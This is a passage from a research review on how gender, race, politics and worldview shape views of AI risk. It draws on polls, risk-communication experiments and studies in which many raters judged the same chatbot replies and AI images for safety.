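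The four values predicted attitudes fairly well. Including paths from values to attitudes raised the share of variation the model explained from 13% to 27% for perceived benefit to oneself, and from 8% to 20% for support for government regulation. Some of this improvement was almost guaranteed, because agreeing that "technology has become dangerous and unmanageable" is already close to expressing an opinion about AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also assumed that values shape attitudes to AI and not the reverse, and they acknowledge that models with other causal paths could fit the data equally well.

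Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, found a similar pattern in World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. Optimism about science and technology in general was the strongest predictor of thinking AI is good for humanity, and it was among the leading predictors in every country. They also sorted people into eleven profiles by their broader values and social position, without using their views on AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49% to 62% across the profiles, and most of the disagreement was between people with the same profile. People's feelings about technology seem to reveal more about their view of AI than their beliefs about how society should be ordered do.

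Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) make a stronger claim for cultural theory in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*. They sorted 5,255 respondents to an earlier Pew survey into four groups by their answers on AI risk, and found that the groups also differed in their concerns about road safety. They take this as evidence that worldviews shape how people perceive risk. But a general tendency to worry would produce the same link between concerns about AI and road safety, whatever people thought about hierarchy or the free market.

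The Georgia Tech students are the group in the 2021 study most relevant to judging who works on AI. They were 81% men, 48% Asian, 41% white and 3% Black. Their support for AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's on a five-point scale, yet they were also more egalitarian and less individualist. Their enthusiasm therefore can't come from the hierarchical, individualist outlook that went with low risk ratings among white men in 2004. They were still wary of AI in weapons, policing and recommendation systems, as the public was, and were more likely than the public to want the government to regulate the first two.

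### Conservatives, liberals and AI since 2021

American conservatives worried less than other people about pollution and climate change in the surveys from 2004 to 2010, but early on they saw more risk in some uses of AI. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 400 online workers to rate the risk of relying on AI from 0 to 100. With age, gender, income and education held constant, each standard deviation increase in social conservatism was associated with an increase in perceived risk of 0.14 standard deviations for medical diagnosis and 0.22 for driverless cars. The increase for AI in general, 0.08, was not statistically significant.

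In the same regressions, gender had its usual effect, with women rating AI as riskier than men did by 11 points for diagnosis, 10 for cars and 7 for AI in general. The effect of gender was thus in the same direction as for environmental hazards, while the effect of ideology was reversed.

In a second sample of 502 people, conservatism predicted perceived risk when the stakes were high, as with AI that drives a car (0.27), but not when they were low, as with AI that recommends music (0.04). Castelo and Ward think conservatives are more sensitive to threats. If so, conservatives should also worry more than liberals about climate change and nuclear accidents, but they worry less.

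The results from O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest a better explanation, which is that conservatives objected more to AI taking over from doctors and drivers than to AI that serves the police and the army. In their larger sample, conservatives were also less supportive of AI in general, but more supportive of it for predictive policing and autonomous weapons. This fits the idea that people judge a hazard by what it means for a social order they value. In the 2004 survey, perceived danger from abortion rose with hierarchy and fell with individualism. Attitudes to AI in 2021 may have followed the same pattern, if social conservatism stands in for hierarchy, but nobody predicted this beforehand.

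The political pattern had changed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one.

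These polls asked different questions, which could account for some of the apparent change. But views on a single subject also shifted. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

People's basic views about hierarchy and self-reliance are unlikely to have changed that much in three years. Liberals more probably came to see AI differently, and the people in charge of it may be part of the reason. In January 2026, under a Republican administration, the main groups where most voters trusted the government to regulate AI were supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement, Republican men and people who called themselves very conservative, according to Fox News. The white men who gave low risk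 ratings in the 1994 survey also trusted government and industry to manage technology more than other people did. If the political gap depends on trust in those in charge, it could change again after an election.

A rough calculation suggests that differences in party membership don't fully explain the gender gap. In the AIPI sample, about 44% of women and 27% of men were Democrats, while 30% of women and 37% of men were Republicans. If women and men in the same party gave the same answers to YouGov's question about very serious risks, these differences would produce a gender gap of only about 2.5 points.

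### Everyday harms and catastrophe

People who are concerned about AI may be thinking of job loss, stolen passwords or human extinction. When Kennedy and colleagues asked people who rated the risks of AI as high to explain why, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, about 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

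The gaps between groups also depend on the harm in question. Travis M. of Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychology studies, asked Americans in October 2025 about 16 concerns, from discrimination to the suffering of AI systems. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Being a woman and being spiritual each modestly predicted more concern, and the whole regression explained 8% of the variation. On jobs, research described by Northeastern University (2026) found that women were more sceptical than men only when AI's economic effects were uncertain.

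Poll results about AI catastrophe vary widely with the wording of the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that in a survey of 3,008 registered voters that May and June, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, and only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People can be concerned about an outcome they think is unlikely, and those who think it likely may still care more about prices or health care. In the Quinnipiac poll, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

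The clearest recent difference in worry about catastrophe is political. Worry rose among liberals, and in the YouGov survey about technology, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about AI ending the human race. The parties differ much more over whether AI's risks are "very serious", so part of that larger gap probably reflects concern about other harms.

An older survey suggests a different racial pattern from Pew's. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. Black respondents appeared somewhat more concerned than white or Hispanic respondents. If that is still true, Black Americans may worry more than white Americans about human extinction from AI, while being less likely to expect AI to harm society overall, as Pew found. But the two surveys are almost three years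 apart, and opinion has changed a great deal in that time.

The gender gap in worry about AI catastrophe is less well documented than the gap in general attitudes, but lack of experience with AI is an even less convincing explanation for it than for the general gap. In another 2023 poll, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Younger people tended to be more worried about extinction in 2023, and they also use AI more, so using the tools may have had little effect on people's worry.

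## Experiments that vary information, speakers or odds

Surveys have established that women worry more about AI than men do, but it takes an experiment to show what would widen or narrow the gap. In an experiment, researchers randomly decide who reads which text, so the groups start out alike on average in age, income, outlook and everything else. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the text caused the difference. But researchers can't assign anyone a gender or a race. An experiment might show that the gender gap grows when people read about uncertain benefits, but not which of the many differences between women and men make them react differently.

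The most important result in such a study is the interaction effect, which is the gap among people who read one text minus the gap among people who read the other. If half the women and half the men read each text, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the text's average effect. Detecting an interaction as big as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people.

### Changing the odds that AI creates jobs

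*Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence*, by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, January 2026), surveyed 3,049 adults in the United States and Canada in November 2023, using YouGov's opt-in panel. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. Both averages are slightly below the scale's midpoint. Euronews (2026) reported that women were about 11% more likely than men to say the risks outweighed the benefits, but 11% is the relative difference between the two averages, not between the shares of women and men who held that view.

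The researchers tested two explanations, risk aversion and risk exposure (how likely a person is to bear the harm if it occurs). To measure risk aversion, they asked whether respondents would prefer a guaranteed $1,000 or a 50% chance of $2,000, which are worth the same on average. Women chose the guaranteed money more often than men did.

There was a clear gender gap in perceived AI risk only among people who took the guaranteed money. Among those who preferred the gamble, women and men saw about the same amount of risk. This links the gap to risk aversion, but the larger share of risk-averse women doesn't fully explain it. If, for example, 70% of women and 60% of men took the $1,000, and people who did so rated AI's risks one point higher, that difference would account for only 0.1 points of the 0.49-point gap. If it explained the whole gap, women and men who gave the same answer would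 also agree about AI, but the risk-averse ones did not. One possible reason is that a single question can't distinguish mild from strong caution. Many of the women who took the $1,000 might also have settled for $800, while fewer of the men would have. The answer also depends on how badly someone needs the money.

The researchers used education and occupation as stand-ins for exposure to AI, since no one knows which jobs it will eventually affect. They reasoned that people with degrees can adapt more easily, and that women hold many of the clerical, administrative and service jobs that AI might replace. People with degrees did see less risk. But ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* reports that women saw more risk than men at the same level of education. According to Fortune (2026), women also saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to complement their jobs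 or automate them.

Exposure therefore seems to explain differences between people with more and less education better than it explains the gender gap. Education is also an awkward stand-in for exposure, because women are overtaking men in higher education (Hedrih 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). If a degree protects people from disruption, that trend should make women less worried than men. But the stand-ins are crude, and a woman and a man with similar degrees may work in fields with very different prospects.

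In the experiment, researchers asked respondents to imagine a company considering generative AI. They varied the stated chance that the company would gain more jobs than it lost, from 100% down to 30%, and asked how strongly respondents supported the plan on a five-point scale. The researchers had registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to choose a hypothesis to fit the results. When a net gain was certain, women supported the plan almost as strongly as men. When the chance was 30%, women averaged 2.63 and men 2.98.

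Because the researchers assigned the odds at random, the worse odds must have caused the wider gap. But going from 100% to 30% makes the outcome less certain and also makes job gains less likely, so the gap could have widened because women dislike uncertainty more than men do or because they care more about jobs. A scenario with a 0% chance of a net gain could help separate these explanations. The outcome would be certain again, so the gap should narrow if dislike of uncertainty caused it, but should be widest at 0% if concern about jobs did.

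ScienceBlog also reports that women's support for government regulation varied with the predicted effect on jobs, while men's barely changed. Either explanation could account for this.

A guaranteed gain in jobs is also far from what most people expect. In the survey reported in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, few respondents thought AI would help workers through more hiring or higher wages. So outside the experiment, women and men are probably reacting to prospects closer to the 30% scenario, where they disagreed.

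Part of the original 0.49-point gap may reflect differences in expected benefits rather than in perceived danger. When Borwein and colleagues asked open-ended questions, women more often expressed doubt that AI had benefits, while men more often mentioned efficiency and advances in medicine and science. Pew's 2026 survey also found a wider gender gap in optimism than in pessimism.

The experiment covered only jobs, and gaps over other AI risks may have different causes. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* found a larger gender gap in frequent use of generative AI among people worried about AI's effect on mental health (24% of men and 12% of women) than among people worried about job losses (13% and 10%). This is only weak evidence, because these survey figures compare use and don't show what causes perceived risk.

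Nobody can confidently state the odds of many hazards that a safety team considers, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. If uncertainty causes the gap between women and men, they may disagree most about the hazards with the least evidence. But if AI companies mainly attract people who are willing to gamble on a career, the women and men on their staff may resemble the respondents who chose the lottery, who showed little or no gap. The wide gap among Pew's AI experts is a reason to doubt that such selection removes the difference entirely.

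### Giving people the same information

If people disagree because they know different things, giving them the same facts should reduce the disagreement. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* with an online survey about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. Of the roughly 1,850 American adults surveyed in December 2006, more than 80% had heard little or nothing about the subject.

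About 1,500 people read only a short definition. The other 350 or so also read two paragraphs, in random order. One described possible benefits, including stain-resistant clothing, faster computers and new treatments for disease. The other described possible risks, including harm from breathing in the materials and invisible devices that could threaten privacy. Everyone answered on a four-point scale, where 1 meant that the risks greatly outweighed the benefits and 4 meant the reverse, so higher averages in the table mean less concern.

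| | Definition only | Definition and both paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Men | 2.81 | 2.91 |
| Women | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| White respondents | 2.67 | 2.76 |
| Black respondents | 2.32 | 2.02 |

The overall average was almost the same with the paragraphs (2.65) as without them (2.66), but the gaps between groups differed. Egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable to nanotechnology than hierarchical individualists among people who read only the definition, but 0.24 points less favourable among those who also read the paragraphs. The information did not narrow the gap between women and men either. That gap was 0.31 points without the paragraphs and 0.46 with them, although the increase was not statistically significant.

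The racial gap grew from 0.35 to 0.74 points, a larger change than in the gap between worldviews. Kahan and colleagues suggest this is because race and worldview are related. That may be so, but if the smaller group matched the national population, only about 40 Black respondents read the paragraphs, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which more readily count a difference in the predicted direction as significant.

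Kahan and colleagues think people credited the information that suited their values and dismissed the rest. A simpler possibility is that people believed every sentence in both paragraphs but disagreed about whether better computers are worth some loss of privacy. Answering the question required that kind of comparison. The experiment is good evidence that giving people the same information can leave their views further apart, but it doesn't show that anyone misread the facts.

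The experiment also shows why a favourable opinion among well-informed people can mislead. Of those who had already heard some or a lot about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the others. But the first group also saw less risk in mad cow disease, nuclear power and private gun ownership, which knowledge of nanotechnology can't explain. Among people new to the subject, the average was 2.51 whether or not they read the paragraphs.

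The people who had chosen to learn about nanotechnology were an unusual group. In the researchers' model, a white man with a doctorate and a fairly individualist outlook had a 63% chance of being familiar with it, compared with 10% for a Black respondent who was average in other respects. People who took an early interest in AI may also have differed from the public before they learned anything about it.

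Reassuring information can increase worry. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a later experiment in which some people read that nanotechnology could help with dangers such as arsenic in groundwater or biological weapons. These readers came to see nanotechnology as riskier, perhaps because the text had made them anxious.

*RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* reports a similar but small effect in an experiment on about 2,170 people in Germany and Greece. Those who read a conceptual explanation of precautions against radio-frequency fields, such as those from mobile phones, perceived slightly more risk than those who read a basic text (*d* = 0.13), even when asked to assume that the precautions were in place. Women perceived more risk than men in both countries, by about a quarter of a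 standard deviation. The choice of text affected the size of this gap in Germany but not in Greece, so there is no sign of a wording that reliably closes it.

### Changing who makes the argument

People usually learn about a risk from someone else, and they may put more trust in a person who seems to share their values. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this with proposals to vaccinate all American girls against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Hierarchists and individualists tend to worry least about pollution, but the researchers expected both groups to see the vaccine as risky, hierarchists because it seemed to condone sex outside traditional norms and individualists because they disliked compulsion.

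The study included 1,538 adults. In April 2007, 254 of them gave their opinions without reading any arguments, and another 252 first read an argument for vaccination and one against it. The argument for vaccination was that the vaccine protected against the virus types behind 70% of the cancers HPV causes. The argument against it was that the vaccine did not protect against the types behind the other 30%, and that it could have side effects and create a false sense of security.

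In August, 1,032 more people read the same arguments, each shown with a photograph of its supposed author and a list of his books. The researchers had invented four policy experts, one for each combination of worldviews. The hierarchical individualist had written "The War on American Manhood" and "Why Big Government Doesn't Work". The egalitarian communitarian's books included "People Before Profit!" Earlier tests had confirmed that people inferred the intended values from these details. The researchers randomly assigned which two experts each person saw and which side each expert took.

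The table shows estimated perceived risk on a scale from 1 to 4 for people with moderately strong worldviews.

| | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments without authors | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Authors on the expected sides | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Authors on the opposite sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Authors equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

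Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians both saw more risk when they read the arguments than when they read none, but the increase was larger among hierarchical individualists. The gap between the groups was widest when the hierarchical individualist expert opposed vaccination and the egalitarian communitarian expert supported it. It nearly disappeared when the experts switched sides. The estimated reduction in the gap is 0.67 points, with a margin of error of about 0.47, so the speakers clearly had an effect, but its size is uncertain.

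Kahan and colleagues recommend debates in which people with varied values appear on both sides. The gap was 0.83 with authors on the expected sides and 0.50 with authors equally close to the reader's values, but it was nearly as small, at 0.57, when the arguments had no authors. The experiment therefore gives more reason to avoid predictable pairings of speaker and message than to expect a varied set of speakers to produce agreement. The comparison with anonymous arguments is less secure, because that part of the study took place four months earlier.

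Choosing speakers to surprise people could backfire. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls, which might have reassured other conservatives. Then it emerged that Merck, the vaccine's manufacturer, had contributed to his re-election campaign, and the state legislature overturned the order. Kahan and colleagues use the episode to warn that people who suspect manipulation may become more confident in their original view.

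The researchers made all four invented experts white men so that the speakers' race and gender would not be confused with their apparent values. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would respond differently to the same warning from a woman or a Black man.

### Trying to change worldview

In these experiments the researchers measured people's worldviews but didn't change them, so the results, like those of the surveys, leave it uncertain whether worldview affects how people perceive risk. Lord tried to settle this in the 2017 British experiment by making people more egalitarian and then checking whether their perception of risk changed.

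Of the 594 adults in the experiment, 317 read what seemed to be an extract from a research report. It described support for equality as still normal in Britain after the 2016 vote to leave the European Union, and cited an invented poll. They then answered questions that reminded them of death. These questions were based on earlier research suggesting that reminders of death make people hold more firmly to their society's values. The other 277 adults were the control group.

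The treatment had little or no effect on worldview. The treated group averaged 3.50 on the hierarchy scale and the control group 3.58, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.30). The treated group rated climate change as somewhat riskier (7.26 against 6.72), but the overall difference across the six hazards whose ratings Lord expected to change was not statistically significant.

Lord then looked only at treated people who had found the extract both believable and convincing. They rated climate change at 7.87, well above the control group, as Lord had predicted. But this comparison loses the advantage of random assignment, because people who readily believe that Britain values equality may have been more worried about the climate to begin with. The group was also small, with only 53 people by a count from the published statistics. Contrary to Lord's prediction, they rated teenage pregnancy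 as riskier than the control group did.

Participants rated the extract only 2.9 out of 5 on average for how believable and convincing it was, so a better text might have a larger effect. Lord thinks worldviews may be too stable for a short exercise to change, and suggests assigning people to clubs with different social structures for a longer period, which is similar to Kahan's proposal to assign people to different workplaces. Until someone succeeds in changing people's worldviews, experiments can show that people with different worldviews respond differently to the same text, but not that their worldviews are the reason.

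### Briefing a safety team

The nanotechnology and vaccine experiments suggest that members of a company's safety team who read the same test results before a model's release won't necessarily reach the same judgment, even if they all read carefully. Safety staff know far more than the participants in those experiments, who read a few paragraphs about an unfamiliar subject, and they can run another test when they disagree. Kahan and Rejeski warn that their results don't translate directly into practical advice, and call for trials with real experts and real data. But expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, since the toxicologists in the earlier surveys disagreed widely about the same four animal tests.

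A team could at least find out whether its members disagree about the probability of harm or about whether to accept it. If they disagree only about acceptance, more testing may not settle the argument. New evidence is more likely to help if one member puts the probability that a model would give useful help to someone making a weapon at 1% and another puts it at 20%. If members are asked in a briefing only whether the model is "safe enough", the team won't see which kind of disagreement it has.

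The vaccine experiment also suggests a simple trial. Some teams could read anonymous arguments for and against release and record their estimates before discussing them, while other teams held their usual discussion. If the first group disagreed less, part of the usual disagreement would come from who was speaking.

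## Studies in which many people rate the same AI output

Researchers have paid large, varied groups of people to rate the same chatbot replies and images, to see whether the gaps in national surveys also appear in their ratings. People who rate AI outputs record every judgment, whereas safety teams leave little public record of their disagreements.

### Telling group differences from noise

If two women on a typical small panel call a reply unsafe and two men call it safe, the cause might be gender, a careless click or one unusually strict rater. With 50 women and 50 men, a 30-percentage-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. Because everyone rated the same reply, the gap also can't come from the women having seen worse replies.

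Adding more replies doesn't make up for having few raters. Suppose the share of replies a person calls unsafe varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A comparison of 57 women with 47 men would then typically show a gap of about 4 points by chance, and sometimes 8. The gap would be about as uncertain after 3,500 replies as after 350, because each group would still contain the same strict and lenient people.

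Raters also contradict themselves. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had 96 people rate 990 chatbot conversations, then repeated the exercise four months later with 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part before. Eleven of those 19 changed at least ten of their answers, and one changed 3,199. Ten changes are trivial for a typical rater, who answered about 10,000 questions in each round, but 3,199 would be about a third. On about a quarter of the conversations, the 40 raters split almost evenly between safe and unsafe, so a panel of three would decide those cases more or less by chance.

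### The DICES conversations

Those 990 conversations became the larger part of DICES, a Google dataset in which people try to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. Aroyo and colleagues built the smaller part to compare raters of different races, ages and genders within one country.

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Who rated what | Each rater saw some conversations | Every rater saw all 350 |
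| Ratings per conversation | 60–70 | 123 |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |
| Raters removed as unreliable | 13 | 19 |

Raters answered questions about whether the chatbot's last reply could directly help someone do serious harm, incited hatred, repeated demonstrably false theories, took a political side or promoted a brand or celebrity. The researchers counted a rater's overall judgment as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question, so the label covers anything from help with violence to a product endorsement. In DICES-350, raters judged about 60% of the replies safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest.

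To find careless raters, the researchers looked for people who finished suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. In DICES-350, this screening removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women. A man who clicks "safe" throughout to finish quickly gives the same ratings as a man who sees no danger, so keeping such raters could have created a gender gap unrelated to perceived harm. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that unusually frequent disagreement with other raters was also a warning sign. They checked the flagged raters by hand, but a rule like that could remove people who sincerely hold a rare view.

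### The lynching-tree conversation

In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when the user gets back. Of the 104 remaining raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Homan and colleagues report that 36% of the 25 white raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe. Women and men differed much less, at 61% and 55%.

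The percentages represent 9 white raters and 16 Black raters. If we treat them as random samples from larger groups, the true figure could plausibly be 20% to 55% for white raters and 49% to 84% for Black raters, and the 34-point gap could be as small as 5 points or as large as 55. Homan and colleagues also chose this conversation as an illustration, and even if Black and white Americans agreed about all 350 conversations, chance could produce gaps this wide on several of them.

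The subject makes chance a less convincing explanation here. Given the history of lynching in the United States, anyone asked beforehand to name a conversation that would divide Black and white raters might well have picked this one. Subtracting the two groups from the total leaves 56 raters, mostly Asian, Latine or multiracial, of whom 36 (64%) called the reply unsafe. So the white raters differed from the others, as white men did in the hazard surveys of the 1990s.

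### Separating the rater, the item and the group

Comparing percentages one conversation at a time wastes most of the data. Homan and colleagues instead fitted multilevel models to both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and about 101,000 judgments. A multilevel model allows for the fact that judgments come in clusters, because one person makes many of them and many people judge the same conversation. In simplified form:

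$$y_{ij} = \alpha + v_j + u_i + \beta_{\text{race}} + \gamma_{\text{gender}} + \delta_{\text{race, gender}} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *y* is how strongly rater *i* leans towards calling conversation *j* unsafe, and α is the overall average. The term *v* is how unsafe the conversation seems to raters in general, and *u* is how strict the rater is compared with others of the same race and gender. β and γ are the average effects of race and gender, δ is the extra effect of a particular combination of the two, and ε is whatever remains, including careless clicks. The full model also has terms for age, education and the round of data collection.

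The Bayesian model starts with loose assumptions about the size of each effect and revises them using the data. It produces a range of possible values with probabilities attached, which is useful when a group has only ten members. For gender, the model gave an 89% probability that women and men differed in the estimated direction, but only a 38% probability that the difference was large. Race by itself had no clear effect either.

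Some combinations of traits did predict ratings. Suppose South Asian women and East Asian men call 40% of replies unsafe, while South Asian men and East Asian women call 20% unsafe. Men, women and both ethnic groups then each average 30%, so gender and ethnicity predict the 20-point difference only when combined.

The DICES estimates resemble a milder version of this pattern. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem. The odds of an East Asian woman calling a conversation unsafe were about half those of a white man. Women reported more problems than men among white and South Asian raters, but fewer among East Asian raters. The gender gap was also weakest among Asian Americans in the 1997–98 hazard survey.

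There are two reasons to be cautious about these combinations. Many of the 46 South Asian raters probably lived in India, and the model has no term for country, so some of the apparent effect of ethnicity may be a difference between Indian and American raters. Adding the combinations also barely improved the model's predictions of what a new rater would say, though they may still describe real differences.

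### Ratings of AI-generated images

A second Google project collected ratings of 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. It recruited about 630 people in equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each person rated about 50 images, and each image received about 32 ratings. At least three papers analyse the same data, so agreement among them doesn't count as replication.

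*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) reports average scores on a scale from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe). Raters said how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

| | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
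| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |

Women gave higher scores than men, and white raters gave the lowest scores of any ethnic group on both questions. The differences are modest. With ties split evenly, a randomly chosen woman gave a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen man about 55 times in 100, and a randomly chosen Black rater gave a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater about 57 times in 100. If the scores followed bell curves, the gaps would be roughly 0.18 and 0.25 standard deviations, within the range Nelson calculated for the gender gap in hazard surveys.

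The gaps also depend on whether raters are asked about harm to themselves or to others. Women and men differed by 0.23 points on the first question but only 0.09 on the second, and the gap between Black and white raters fell from 0.43 to 0.20. Evidently people disagree less when they predict other people's reactions than when they report their own. Instructing raters to judge on behalf of users may therefore shrink group differences.

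Averages can't show whether a group shares a distinctive view or just scores everything a little higher. *GRASP* (2023) proposed a measure that can, by dividing agreement within a group by agreement between its members and everyone else. A result above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) calculated 1.12 for Black raters, 1.04 for women and 0.98 for men. The highest value, 1.39, was for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Overall agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even members of the distinctive groups disagreed with each other a lot.

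#### Do people react more strongly to images of their own group?

Women might score the images higher because so many of the sexual ones depict women. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, tested this by removing the 350 images that were sexual or about gender. They also removed the 200 about race or nationality and compared white raters with everyone else.

Neither removal made much difference to the gap that Wang and colleagues tracked. They calculated how much higher each group scored harm to others than harm to self, and compared the groups on that difference rather than on the harm scores themselves. The difference was 0.155 points smaller for women than for men with all the images, and 0.140 points smaller without the sexual and gender-related ones. Between white and other raters, the gap was 0.071 points with all the images and 0.074 without those about race and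 nationality.

This is fairly good evidence that women's scores don't simply reflect offence at pictures of women, especially as women's harm scores still differed significantly from men's after the removal. It is weaker evidence about race, because the test treated all nonwhite raters and all race-related images alike, even though an image of Black men, for example, doesn't show a South Asian rater's own group. A better test would match each rater to images of their own group.

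### When experts and the crowd disagree

For the expert labels in DICES-350, one in-house specialist rated each conversation and a pool of five then verified the rating. Aroyo and colleagues found that the experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% (about 105 conversations), while the experts said safe and the crowd said unsafe in 4% (14 conversations).

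The toxicologists in earlier surveys saw less risk than the public, but these experts saw more. This is probably partly because they write the guidelines for raters, so they know which replies break a rule. Majority voting also contributes, because the crowd's label is still "safe" if only 40 of 104 raters notice a violation.

In the image project, by contrast, Rastogi and colleagues found in 2024 that the crowd considered 25% of the images unsafe although most of the policy-trained experts had passed them. The disagreement was greatest for images involving stereotypes and bias. The researchers take this as a sign that the safety policies may have gaps.

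The way the researchers chose the images explains at least part of the reversal. They selected 1,000 from a collection of about 5,200, giving priority to images that had divided the experts, especially those that two of the five had called unsafe. A majority of the experts had judged 53% of the original collection unsafe, but only 24% of the final 1,000. Only 55 of the 2,308 images that all five experts had called unsafe remained. The crowd therefore had many more chances to be stricter than the experts than to be more lenient. The researchers also used the higher of each rater's two harm scores, which made the crowd look even stricter.

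Neither project can show whether the experts' training or their backgrounds caused these disagreements. For the images, the researchers did not know the experts' race, gender or age. In DICES-350, experts and the crowd disagreed on a third of the conversations, so whether a company uses experts may matter more than the mix of women and men in its crowd.

### How much do demographics explain?

Other researchers have mostly found that a rater's background predicts little about their answers. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten sets of ratings of qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Traits of the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation, while differences between the texts explained up to about 70%. The 10.6% figure came from a dataset that also recorded attitudes and behaviour, so age, gender and race alone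 would explain less. For comparison, a similar set of traits explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

A low percentage is what we should expect from gaps of the size found in hazard surveys. If two groups of equal size differ by *d* standard deviations, membership of the groups explains this share of the variation:

$$\frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4}$$

With *d* = 0.35, the share is 3%. With the image project's gender gap of about 0.18, it is less than 1%. So Hu and Collier's result doesn't contradict the hazard surveys, because a gap of similar size sounds smaller when it is reported as a share.

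*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. The researchers trained a model to predict how 5,002 people would rate the toxicity of online comments, then added components for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups. For women, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without the added components, 62.25 with the real groups and 62.41 with the random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant.

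However, the model had already been trained on about 22 ratings from each person. Once we know that someone is strict, learning that she is a woman may add nothing, even if women are stricter on average. The study also left out race. It is good evidence against using gender as a substitute for a person's own ratings, but it doesn't show that women and men rate alike.

Demographics can be more useful for predicting how divided a panel will be than for predicting what each member will say. In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) predicted the level of disagreement more accurately when they knew the raters' gender, ethnicity and education.

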